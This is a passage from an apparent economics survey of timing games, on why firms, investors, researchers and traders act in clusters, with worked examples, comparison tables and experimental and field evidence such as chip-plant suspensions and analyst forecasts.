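The larger firm has better information because it is more likely to have customers. Suppose it gets four customers a month on average while the market is alive, the smaller firm gets one, and neither gets any once the market is dead. A month without customers then lowers the odds that the market is alive by a factor of about 55 for the larger firm, but only 2.7 for the smaller one. The larger firm therefore notices the decline sooner, but it also has more business to lose by closing. Cetemen and Margaria give conditions under which the larger firm leaves first and others under which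 the smaller one does.

In Murto and Välimäki's exit game, a firm that stays open encourages the others to stay, without hurting itself. A duopolist would rather have the market to itself, but staying open makes its rival more optimistic and delays the rival's exit. Cetemen and Margaria find that this effect can be strong enough to make leaving the best choice whatever the rival does. Presumably the effect matters more for the larger firm, because the larger firm's decision to stay is more convincing.

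### Fields of research, new technologies and networks

Scientists face a similar choice when they specialise, since it is hard to change fields later. Baccara, Levy and Razin, in *Research Waves* (2025), assume that news about a field arrives faster when more people work in it. If the only possible news is bad, silence is encouraging, and as long as no news comes, everybody ends up joining one field in a single bandwagon. If the only possible news is good, there are two surges, one into each field, and then a slow stream of people into the field that looked worse at the start. The kind of news that a field produces therefore affects whether its researchers arrive all at once or in stages. (Search teams can break up in waves as well, even if their members hide nothing from one another.)

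In other recent work, players see either more than one another's decisions or only some of them. *Gradual learning from incremental actions* (Laiho, Murto and Salmi, 2025) considers a new technology whose results become public gradually as people adopt it, so nobody has to guess what the early adopters know. But people still ignore the value of the information their own adoption gives others, so the timing of adoption differs from what would be best for society.

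In *Network and timing effects in social learning* (Hann-Caruthers, Pan and Tamuz, 2024), each person sees only her network neighbours' past actions. Acting is costly and irreversible, and everyone has a reason to wait and see what her neighbours do. Patient people eventually act as they would if they knew the truth when the network is a regular directed tree, whose links branch uniformly, but not when it is a line.

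## Which assumptions produce clusters, and of what kind

The table compares the three founding models with the later models of new investment and of exit.

| | Auction (Bulow and Klemperer) | Half-built plants (Caplin and Leahy) | New investment (Chamley and Gale) | Forecasts (Gul and Lundholm) | Exit (Murto and Välimäki) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | Each buyer's valuation | Each firm's reports on demand | Whether a firm has an option to invest | Each forecaster's signal | Whether a firm has had a customer |
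| Who moves first | The buyer with the highest valuation | Firms with a long run of bad reports | Any option holder, at random | The forecaster with the most extreme signal | Any firm without customers, at random |
| What the first move reveals | The highest valuation | The state of demand, if there are many firms | That one more option exists | The first forecaster's exact signal | That one more firm has had no customers |
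| What keeps everyone from waiting | The stock may run out | Each month of building costs money | Delay reduces the payoff | Delay is costly, and more so for some signals | Each month in the market costs money |
| What clusters | Timing, at a single price | Timing | Timing, both of investing and of giving up | Content, and the timing of the last two forecasts | Timing |
| Is the outcome efficient? | Yes, the highest valuations win | No, firms make the right choice too late | No, firms delay and miss good projects | Accurate forecasts, but costly delay | No, nearly all choose correctly, but too late |

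The auction is the only efficient case in the table. It is also the only one with private values, so none of its buyers withholds evidence that the others need. In the other models, a player who acts early gives the others useful information and gets nothing for it. Clusters appear in every column, so this contrast is only about efficiency.

### The auction as a race into a new market

In the market-entry version of Bulow and Klemperer's auction, a new market opens on a known date and can profitably support *K* firms but not *K* + 1. The price of a place is the cost of tying up money before the opening, so it falls as that date approaches.

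Suppose five firms compete for three places. A plant costs $20 million and the interest rate is 10 percent. Each firm's valuation is what a place would be worth to it if it built its plant on opening day, and the highest valuation is $8 million. If valuations are uniformly distributed, the firm with the highest valuation invests about a year and a half before the opening, when being early costs it 0.4 × $8 million, or $3.2 million, in interest. Any firm with a valuation above $5.3 million then invests on the same day.

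If none does, the price of a place has to fall to $2.7 million before anybody else will invest. This takes almost three months, and every firm knows that nobody will invest until then. This lull replaces the price crash that occurs in the auction.

The other firms learn from the first firm's investment only that there is one fewer place and that one rival was keen to invest. An outsider might wrongly think that the investment had made them more optimistic about the market.

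The comparison is weakest when too many firms follow at once. Firms can't go back to an earlier date the way a seller can go back to a high price, so there has to be another way to allocate the places.

### Choosing an amount instead of yes or no

Caplin and Leahy's firms and Chamley and Gale's investors can only go ahead or hold back, which hides how confident they are. Real investors also choose how much to invest. Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, show that this choice prevents herds when investors act in a fixed order, but not when they can choose when to act. They define a herd as a state in which everybody acts alike whatever their signals, with a worse result than if all the signals had been public.

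In an invented example, each investor has $1 million. If she puts a share *x* of it into a project, she gets back 1.1 × (3*x* − *x*²) million dollars if demand is strong and nothing if it is weak. Strong and weak demand are equally likely at first, and signals are right 70 percent of the time. The best amount depends on how likely she thinks strong demand is:

- at 30 percent, nothing
- at 50 percent, $590,000
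- at 70 percent, $850,000
- at 84 percent, $960,000.

Suppose investors move in a fixed order and choose how much to invest. A first investor with a good signal invests $850,000. The second then invests $960,000 if her own signal is good and $590,000 if it is bad. With a yes-or-no choice, she would have invested either way. Because the amount reveals the signal of everyone who invests, an investment herd cannot form.

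Herds in which nobody invests can still form, however. If the first two investors have bad signals, both invest nothing, and the public estimate of the chance of strong demand falls to 16 percent. A third investor with a good signal raises her own estimate only to 30 percent, so she also invests nothing. Because investment can't go below zero, her choice is the same as theirs, and others can't tell that her signal was better.

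In Chari and Kehoe's version with free timing, one signal arrives each period and goes to a single investor, chosen at random. Everybody can invest at any time, but only once. Suppose a period's delay reduces the project's return by 3 percent. Investors without a signal wait at first, because they may learn in the next period that the project is bad. If the first signal is good, its recipient invests $850,000, and everyone else then thinks there is a 70 percent chance of strong demand.

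At this point, no single investor gains by waiting, because the others are about to invest and their behaviour would no longer reveal later signals. They all invest in the next period, about $830,000 each, based on one signal that is wrong three times in ten. An investor who receives a bad signal in that period invests only about $560,000, which reveals what she knows, but nobody is left to use it. If all the signals had been public, the investors would have done better to wait for another one.

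Gul and Lundholm's forecasters also choose a precise number and decide when to act, yet every signal gets used because each forecaster has one from the start. In Chari and Kehoe's model, most signals have yet to arrive when the rush begins.

Two other remedies for herding work when investors act in a fixed order but can fail when they choose their timing. In a fixed order, a market price that adjusts to each trade reveals investors' signals and prevents herds of investment. Conversation also works, since nobody in the queue has a reason to lie. With free timing, herds return even when there is a market price, and they can return when investors talk if those who invest early earn slightly more. But when investment is a yes-or-no choice and investors lose little enough by waiting, Chari and Kehoe find essentially the same outcomes whether investors act in a fixed order or choose their timing.

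### Search teams with nothing to hide

Exit waves can occur without private information. In Cetemen and colleagues' model of search teams, all members see every result. Each result builds on the previous one, so results change gradually and at random. Members pay a running cost while they search. A member who leaves collects the value of the best result so far and gains nothing from later ones.

Each member leaves when the latest result has fallen a fixed distance below the best one. For a given team, this distance is

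(team's search speed)² ÷ (2 × the member's own running cost).

A member gains from continuing to search only if the team sets a new record. The further the latest result is below the record, the longer a new record is likely to take, and the running costs continue in the meantime. Only the gap between the two results matters, so a team with a best result of 100 and a latest result of 90 has the same prospects of improvement as one with 50 and 40.

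Members with different costs tolerate different gaps, but they can still leave at the same time because each departure slows the team and reduces the gap that the remaining members tolerate. Suppose firms A and B each contribute a speed of 1, and A's running cost is 1 a month while B's is 0.5. Their combined speed is 2, so A tolerates a gap of 4 ÷ 2 = 2 and B a gap of 4 ÷ 1 = 4. When results fall 2 below the record, A leaves. B's speed alone is 1, so it now tolerates a gap of only 1 ÷ 1 = 1. The gap is already 2, so B leaves at the same moment. B would carry on alone only if its cost were less than a quarter of A's.

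In Murto and Välimäki's exit game, the others follow because an exit is bad news. In the team game, by contrast, B learns nothing new from A's exit but loses a partner. The dates of the members' exits are random, but their order is predictable because it depends only on costs and on how the members' efforts combine.

Cetemen and colleagues also let members choose how fast to search. In their two-member example, the members leave together only if one's effort can substitute for the other's. The member with lower costs then does most of the searching and wants to stop first, and the other can't continue without that help. If each member's effort is useful only alongside the other's, they leave one after the other.

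When efforts are substitutes, members search too slowly and give up too soon because they ignore how their work benefits their partners. The exit wave itself isn't necessarily a mistake, since a planner acting for the whole team might also have members with different costs leave together, though perhaps in different groups.

This finding depends on discoveries building on one another. If each result were an independent draw, members would stop after a very good result instead of a bad one, and an exceptionally good one would make them all stop at once.

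### When the race to be early is enough

Firms that know everything about one another can also invest at the same time without being partners. *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) models a market where the cost of entry falls over time and each new entrant reduces the profits of the firms already there. Each firm wants to enter before its rivals, but also to wait for a lower cost. Two firms always enter at different times, but when there are three, the first two may enter at the same time.

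The reasoning runs backwards from the last entry. The third firm has no rival left to beat, so it enters when the falling cost makes entry most profitable. The second firm shares the market with only one rival until the third arrives. The two firms still outside therefore compete to be second, which pushes the second entry earlier until the extra cost of entering early cancels the advantage over being third. A firm that wants a period of monopoly has to enter earlier still, at an even higher cost. If a monopolist earns little more than each firm in a duopoly, this isn't worthwhile, and the first two firms enter together.

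In one of their numerical examples, the cost of entering the market starts at 20,000 and falls by about 21 percent a year. The interest rate is 10 percent. A firm earns 440 a year when it is alone in the market and 150 when there are three firms. If it earns 240 when there are two, solving the model gives entries after 10.5, 12.4 and 15.9 years. If it earns 300 when there are two, the first two firms both enter after 11.0 years and the third after 15.9. The higher profit makes entering second more attractive, so the second entry comes earlier. This shortens the time the first firm could have the market to itself, which delays the first entry.

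All three firms end up with the same total payoff, because another firm would compete for any place in the order that offered more. *Competition, timing of entry and welfare in a preemption game* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2013) finds that every entry except the first comes earlier than would be best for society. This haste wastes money, whereas in most of the models in the table the waste comes from delay.

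These firms are identical, but in *Sunk costs, entry and clustering* (2023), three firms with sufficiently different entry costs always enter in order of cost, lowest first.

When one firm's adoption of a technology has sped up adoption by others, researchers have often inferred that the firms learned from one another or benefited from one another's presence. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler show that clusters can form without either. A cluster can even help an observer estimate how much firms reduce each other's profits. Someone who knew the costs in the example and saw entries after 11.0, 11.0 and 15.9 years could work out the profits of 150 and 300, and could infer that a monopolist would earn less than about 490, since otherwise one firm would have entered alone.

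### Wanting to be neither first nor last

Players do better by acting before others in a race and after them in a war of attrition, where each player hopes to outlast the rest. *Rushes in Large Timing Games* (Anderson, Smith and Park, 2017) covers both cases and a third, in which players do best in the middle of the order. Its model has a very large number of identical players and no private information. Each player's payoff depends on when she acts and on what share of the others have acted before her. The paper proves that in the third case some players must act all at once.

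One of their applications is selling out of a bubble. The price keeps rising until the bubble bursts, and the higher it gets, the less likely the bubble is to have survived. A seller's expected proceeds therefore rise at first and then fall. Suppose they peak at a price of 100. They also depend on the share *q* of investors who have already sold, through the factor

(1 − *q*/2) × (1 + *q*).

The first part falls because each sale makes a crash more likely. The second part rises because fund managers who stay in longer outperform those who have left, and attract more clients. Their product is 1 for the first and last sellers and 1.125 for the middle one.

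If investors sell one after another, they must all do equally well, or some would change their dates. Below a price of 100, waiting raises the expected proceeds, so a later place in the order has to be worse to compensate, which is true only for the second half of the sellers. Above 100, waiting lowers the expected proceeds, so a later place has to be better, which is true only for the first half. The first half could therefore sell gradually only above 100, and the second half only below it. But the first half has to sell first, so the investors can't all sell gradually.

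With these numbers, the conditions given by Anderson and colleagues allow two equilibria that withstand small mistakes in timing, so the same investors with the same information might rush at either of two prices. In one equilibrium, three quarters of the investors sell at once when the price reaches about 63, and the rest sell gradually before it reaches 100. In the other, nobody sells below 100, a quarter then sell at an increasing rate, and the remaining three quarters sell at once at about 148.

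Other payoffs allow only one of these patterns. The rush comes early if the first place is better than the average place, which Anderson and colleagues call fear, and late if the last place is better than average, which they call greed. In an earlier model with fewer players, Park and Smith (2008) found that several rushes could occur, separated by periods of slow stopping.

### Hiding a failure in a crowd

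Managers may also wait for a moment when quitting looks less bad. In *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* (Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev, 2013), each manager runs a project whose quality only she knows. Better managers have better projects and persevere for longer, so outsiders take quitting as a sign of low ability. Then a shock forces some managers to quit, whatever their ability. Outsiders can see that a shock has occurred, but not which projects it hit.

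Suppose 1,000 managers are still running projects, with abilities spread evenly from 0 to 100. A shock forces ten of them to quit, and their average ability is 50. A manager with an ability of 5 can now quit too and pass for one of the ten. As more managers do this, outsiders think less of everyone who quits. The process stops when 90 managers with abilities below 9.1 have joined in, because the average ability of all 100 quitters is then also 9.1. A manager at exactly that level has nothing to gain from the crowd. (The example assumes that her project is no longer worth continuing for its own sake.)

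A shock that forces out 1 percent of the projects therefore closes 10 percent of them. When abilities are evenly spread, the share that closes is the square root of the share forced out, so a shock that forces out 5 percent closes about 22 percent. Smaller shocks have a larger multiplier, although larger shocks close more projects in total.

The prospect of a shock also affects managers who never use it as cover. Weak managers hold on, hoping for one. Stronger managers then have to hold on even longer, because anyone who quits early looks worse than before. In the numerical example by Grenadier and colleagues, every project still running after about five years is one its manager would already have abandoned if outsiders could see her ability. They call these projects the "living dead". A moderate risk of a shock can still make the average manager better off, because the shock ends projects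 that would otherwise have dragged on.

The shock needn't be bad for the industry as a whole. Between 2008 and 2011, the price of polysilicon, the main raw material for many solar panels, fell from a peak of $475 a kilogram to less than $40. This helped firms that used a lot of it and ruined some that had invested in alternatives. A manager whose project was already failing could then blame the new prices.

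The managers in this model learn nothing from one another about demand. They quit together because outsiders can't tell them apart, so clustering is partly a way to hide. In Murto and Välimäki's exit game, by contrast, a wave of exits reveals private information.

### Working back from a cluster to its cause

If five of an industry's ten firms close in the same week, we can't tell why from the dates alone. The firms may have learned from one another's exits, depended on one another's work, taken advantage of a shock, or shared a supplier that went bankrupt.

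The models differ on whether others follow an exit that has a known and irrelevant cause, such as a firm closing because its owner has died. In Murto and Välimäki's game nobody follows, because the other firms learn nothing from the closure about whether the firm had customers. In a search team the partners may well follow, since the team is slower whatever the reason for the exit. In the model by Grenadier and colleagues the other managers don't follow, because none of them can claim to have suffered the same misfortune.

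A similar test works for buying. A fire that publicly destroys part of the stock could set off a frenzy in Bulow and Klemperer's auction, where buyers fear the stock will run out before they buy, but it would not do so among people who buy only because they take each purchase as a sign of quality.

A cluster also does not show whether the group has done well or badly. In the auction, a frenzy is part of a process that gives the units to the buyers who value them most. In Chari and Kehoe's model, everyone may rush just as suddenly to invest in a bad project because of one signal.

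The absence of a visible cluster is also weak evidence that none occurred. In Chamley and Gale's model, firms may all give up at the same moment after a period without investment, but records of investment would show only that no firm invested.

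## What experiments and field data show

Somebody who watches an industry shut down can see the closures, but not the private information each manager had. In a laboratory, the experimenter gives the players their private information, so she can check whether waiting or following others made sense given what each player knew. The experiments are less realistic, however, because the players are usually students who earn about $15 to $25 in games that last seconds or minutes.

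### Do people wait for one another?

In Sgroi's experiment, 54 people played in groups of nine. An urn held either two red balls and one white or two white and one red, and the players had to guess which. Each player privately drew a ball twice, putting it back each time. A correct guess in the first minute won £3.50, and the prize fell by 25p a minute. At the end of each minute, everybody could see the guesses made so far.

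A player who drew two balls of the same colour should have guessed at once, because waiting a minute would have cost her 20p on average and gained her half a penny. A player who drew one of each colour had learned nothing and should have waited, because waiting would have cost her 12.5p and gained her 38.5p. Players timed 90 percent of their 216 guesses exactly as predicted, and 99 percent within a minute of the prediction.

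The herds that formed were sometimes wrong. On two extra days, Sgroi told the players the right answer after every game, and a wrong herd formed on each day. In the next game, players waited about 0.4 minutes longer than they should have, compared with 0.06 minutes before. Wrong herds had no such effect when players didn't learn the answer straight away. Two groups are too few to be sure, but people misled by a crowd may respond by watching it for longer.

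This was an easy version of the problem, because each player had one clearly best moment to act. In Chamley and Gale's model, investors are indifferent between investing and waiting, and how often they invest should depend on how much they could learn from the others. Ivanov and colleagues tested this with 270 students at Ohio State University, who played in groups of two or ten in sessions of 24 rounds. In some games all players had the same cost, and in others each player's cost was equally likely to be low or high.

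The table shows how often a player with a good signal and a high cost invested in the first round:

| Players | Costs | Equilibrium | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All high | 49% | 38% |
| 10 | All high | 7% | 39% |
| 2 | Low or high | 0% | 35% |
| 10 | Low or high | 0% | 35% |

The equilibrium rates differ widely across the four games, but the players behaved almost identically in all of them. They didn't seem to notice that they could learn more from nine other players than from one, or that they could learn from low-cost players, who were likely to go first. In the ten-player game with high costs, investing at once earned 0.5 units on average, while waiting and then responding as well as possible would have earned about 1.06. The difference was worth only 28 cents, so the players had little reason to work out the better strategy.

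Players who did wait underreacted to others' investments. In the same ten-player game, a player with a good signal would have done well to invest after seeing two others invest, but players were more likely than not to invest only after seeing five or six. Risk aversion could explain this caution, but not why players ignored the size of the group.

These mistakes should make both surges and collapses milder. In the equilibrium of the two-player game with high costs, when both players have good signals, there is a 26 percent chance that neither ever invests. The observed frequencies imply a chance of about 21 percent, because a quarter of the players who saw no investment in the first round invested anyway.

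The two-player results come from an earlier study, *Hindsight, Foresight, and Insight* (Ivanov, Levin and Peck, 2009), in which players invested more than they would in equilibrium. The players seemed to follow simple rules of thumb instead of calculating what others would do.

Both experiments isolate learning, because one player's choice has no direct effect on another's payoff. In Brindisi, Çelen and Hyndman (2014), *The effect of endogenous timing on coordination under asymmetric information*, each of two players' payoffs also depends directly on whether the other invests. When one player invests early, the other gets evidence that the economy is strong and no longer has to guess what the first player will do. In an earlier version of the paper, Brindisi and Hyndman (2011) report that the evidence about the economy influenced players more than the certainty about the other player's choice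 did. Players were also significantly better off when they could choose their timing than when they had to decide simultaneously.

### What happens when exits become visible

*Clock Games* (Brunnermeier and Morgan, 2008) tested how quickly people follow the first person to sell. The experiment recruited 192 students at Berkeley for 16 sessions of 45 rounds. In each round, six traders held an asset whose price rose by 2 percent every half-second. At a random moment its true value stopped growing, but the price kept rising. Each trader received a message that the price had passed the true value, after a random delay of up to 45 seconds. The first three to sell got the price at the moment they sold, and the other three got only the true value.

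A trader who has received the message wants to wait for a higher price without being the fourth to sell. If sales are hidden, in equilibrium each trader waits a fixed time after her message. If sales are visible, everybody learns from the first one that the price is too high. Only two of the first three places are left, so all the others should sell immediately.

The researchers also ran sessions in which the messages arrived within 50 periods, so that traders could predict one another's timing better. The table gives the results from the later rounds, in periods:

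| | Messages within 90 periods, sales hidden | Messages within 50 periods, sales hidden | Messages within 90 periods, sales visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seller's wait after the message, predicted | 23 | 5 | 14 |
| First seller's wait after the message, observed | 7.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Gap between sales, predicted | 13 | 7 | 1 |
| Gap between first and second sale, observed | 23.5 | 18.6 | 4.2 |
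| Gap between second and third sale, observed | 15.5 | 8.7 | 1.9 |

Making sales visible shortened the gap between the first two sales from about twelve seconds to two seconds. The messages and payoffs followed the same rules in both versions, so common news can't explain the difference. This is unusually direct evidence that one person's exit can cause another's.

But it doesn't show why the others followed. When they see a sale, they learn that somebody thinks the price is too high and that one of the three places is gone. In Murto and Välimäki's exit game, only the information matters, because firms don't compete for places.

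The predicted waits were less accurate. Observed waits were shorter than predicted, partly because the first seller in a group is likely to be impatient, while those who planned to wait longest often never got to sell. But in more than a tenth of the rounds with messages spread over 90 periods, three traders sold before the true value had stopped growing, which should never happen in equilibrium.

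### Rushing when it pays and when it doesn't

Traders can also bunch their trades because they fear the price will move against them. Kendall (2015) studied this in *Rational and Heuristic-Driven Trading Panics in an Experimental Asset Market*, with 64 students in groups of eight. An asset was worth either 0 or 1. Each student got a private signal at the start and could trade once, in any of eight periods. Anyone who waited until the eighth period learned the true value, but meanwhile the price moved with every trade and with new public signals.

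In half the sessions, the first signal was right 75 percent of the time, so everybody should have traded immediately, before the others' trades used up the profit. In the last ten of 30 rounds, players made about three quarters of their trades in the first period and over 90 percent in the first two. A player waited to learn the true value in only one of 320 cases.

In the other sessions, the first signal was right only 54 percent of the time, so everybody should have waited until the end. Instead, half the trades in each session took place by about the second to fourth period. About a third of the players bought as soon as they were confident enough that the asset was good, and sold as soon as they were confident enough that it was bad. This rule ignores the asset's price. If the price is 0.9 and a player thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the asset is worth 1, buying is right four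 times in five but loses 0.1 on average. Players who followed this rule outnumbered those who behaved as the theory predicts by more than five to one.

The rule makes players trade together, because a run of good public news pushes many of them past their thresholds at about the same time. An outsider who saw only the trades could easily mistake this for a rational rush. The published version, *Market Panics, Frenzies, and Informational Efficiency* (Kendall, 2020), reports that rushes are more common when the theory predicts them, but that trend-following makes prices less informative than they should be. *Market rushes* (2020), a summary by the American Economic Association, adds that markets might work better if people could trade only at fixed intervals.

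Park and Sgroi collected over 2,000 trades for *Herding and Contrarianism in a Financial Trading Experiment with Endogenous Timing*. Traders with extreme information tended to trade earliest, as in Smith's model, and those whose information could lead them to herd waited longest. Herding was less common than the theory predicts.

### Models that still lack a direct test

No published experiment appears to use Bulow and Klemperer's selling rule. Brunnermeier and Morgan's clock game is related, since they solve it by treating it as an auction with several winners. But in the clock game the price rises on its own and the traders are selling, so no seller offers more units at the price of the last sale.

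In a fairly simple direct test, an experimenter could give five buyers random valuations and offer them three units at a falling price. The first sale should often lead others to buy at the same price. If she instead raised the price after each sale, as Hörner and Samuelson's seller does, buyers should buy one at a time. Because she assigned the valuations, she could also tell whether the right buyers had joined.

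Ivanov and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment by Ziegelmeyer and others that partly tested Gul and Lundholm's model. Two players each received a whole number between −4 and 4 and had to guess whether the sum was positive or negative. In equilibrium, players with 4 or −4 guess in the first round, those with 3 or −3 in the second, and so on, so the timing of a guess reveals how strong the signal is. But players with 3 or −3 often guessed in the first round too. A player with 3 who does this when the other has −4 wrongly guesses "positive", though she would have learned the answer by waiting one round. Because the players chose between two guesses, the experiment can't show whether letting people choose when to forecast brings their numerical forecasts closer together.

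The experiment closest to exit waves may be *Social and Private Learning with Endogenous Decision Timing*. Its subjects decide when to switch to a safe or a risky new technology, and until they switch, they get new but unreliable information about the risky one in every round. Even subjects who played alone waited too long, so people who delay in a group are not necessarily waiting to watch each other. To find out whether they are, an experimenter has to compare them with people who play alone.

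### Why common news looks like learning

Field researchers rarely see private information, and without it, people who respond to the same news can look as if they are copying one another. Suppose one quarter in five is bad for an industry. In a bad quarter, each firm has a 30 percent chance of suspending its project, and in a good quarter 2 percent. The firms ignore one another. A researcher who can't tell good quarters from bad will still find that a firm suspends 24 percent of the time when a given rival does, and only 6 percent when that rival doesn't. Within bad quarters alone, both figures would be 30 percent.

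*Investment, Private Information, and Social Learning* relies on the economist Charles Manski's list of three reasons why people in a group may behave alike. They may respond to one another's behaviour, they may respond to features of the group, such as its average wealth, or they may be similar people in similar circumstances. Only the first involves one person's actions influencing another's. Even that influence may not be learning, since a rival's exit can also affect what the remaining firms do by leaving them more customers.

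The same source describes a study by Guiso and Schivardi of when Italian manufacturers hired and laid off workers. Firms' decisions followed those of similar firms nearby, but not those of dissimilar firms or firms farther away. This counts against a regional slump as the cause, since that should also affect dissimilar neighbours, and against an industry slump, since that should also affect similar firms elsewhere. A shock to one industry in one region, such as the loss of a large local customer, could still explain the pattern.

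### Half-built chip plants

Rose Cunningham's *Investment, Private Information, and Social Learning* tests Caplin and Leahy's model on 258 semiconductor plants that firms began to build or upgrade between 1995 and mid-2002. Firms suspended or cancelled 39 of these projects, mostly from 1996 to 1998 and from late 2000 to early 2002. If firms learn from one another, a firm should be more likely to suspend a project in a quarter when a larger share of the other active projects is suspended.

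Cunningham took several steps to separate learning from common shocks. She compared suspended projects with completed ones, controlling for each project's cost and technology and for recent growth in semiconductor sales. She also controlled for differences between years, or between years within each region, to capture events such as the Asian financial crisis. Because firms may have expected some changes in sales, she repeated the analysis using only the changes that past sales couldn't predict. Finally, she checked that suspensions elsewhere weren't a linear function of these measures, because the regression couldn't then have separated their effects.

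She found no sign of learning across all plants together, but she did find signs of it among 28 plants that were adopting a new technology, 12-inch silicon wafers instead of the usual eight-inch ones. Firms suspended 12 of these plants. She estimated that when the share of other projects suspended was one percentage point higher, a new-technology plant was 3.6 points more likely to be suspended and a conventional plant was 1.4 points less likely. The regression measures the 3.6 points relative to conventional plants, so the net effect on a new-technology plant is probably closer to 2.2 points.

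Cunningham suggests that firms with an untried technology are less sure of their own information and so pay more attention to others. This fits Caplin and Leahy's model, but cost could also explain the pattern. A 12-inch plant cost $1.3 billion on average, more than twice the average for all projects in the sample. If lenders became wary of very expensive projects, these plants would have stopped together even if their owners had learned nothing from one another. Sales figures also describe the recent past, while a firm building a plant cares about demand when the plant opens. They would not reflect a gloomy forecast that every firm read in the same week.

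The negative result for conventional plants is harder to explain by a common shock, since a shock would make plants seem to follow one another. Cunningham's explanation is that firms keep their plants running in the hope of taking over their rivals' customers. But part of the result could arise because each plant is compared only with the others. Suppose four of 20 active plants suspend in one quarter. For each of those four, three of the 19 other plants suspend, or 16 percent. For each of the remaining 16, four of the 19 others suspend, or 21 percent. The suspension rate among the other plants is therefore always slightly lower for plants that suspend, and the difference is larger in small groups.

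### Which analysts forecast first, and whether the rest add anything

Research on stock analysts has more data to draw on, because analysts publish dated opinions. According to Aghamolla's review, Welch (2000) found that one analyst's buy or sell recommendation has a significant positive influence on the next two analysts' recommendations. Studies by Cooper, Day and Lewis (2001), Clement and Tse (2005) and Keskek, Tse and Tucker (2014) support the idea that analysts with better information forecast earlier.

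Cooper and colleagues also concluded that an analyst's timeliness is a better measure of her ability than the size of her errors. In the illustration of Gul and Lundholm's model, ranking the two forecasters by accuracy would reward the one who waited.

Shroff, Venkataraman and Xin (2014) found that follower analysts' forecasts also contain material information. This is evidence against a complete informational cascade, in which followers would only copy. Clement and Tse found that analysts who cover many industries are more likely to herd, perhaps because they have less specialised knowledge.

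This evidence supports the general idea that analysts learn from one another while still using their own information. It is less informative about Gul and Lundholm's specific mechanism, in which both players are equally well informed and the one with the more extreme signal goes first. The finding that better-informed analysts lead fits Aghamolla's own model and Zhang's model of investment better.

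Publication dates can also mislead about who influenced whom. Aghamolla notes that analysts may see one another's reports through clients before the reports become public, so the second to publish may have influenced the first. Analysts also share sources. A 2015 study by Brown and colleagues concluded that analysts find private conversations with company managers extremely valuable. Two analysts who speak to the same finance director may both raise their forecasts within days without reading each other's work.
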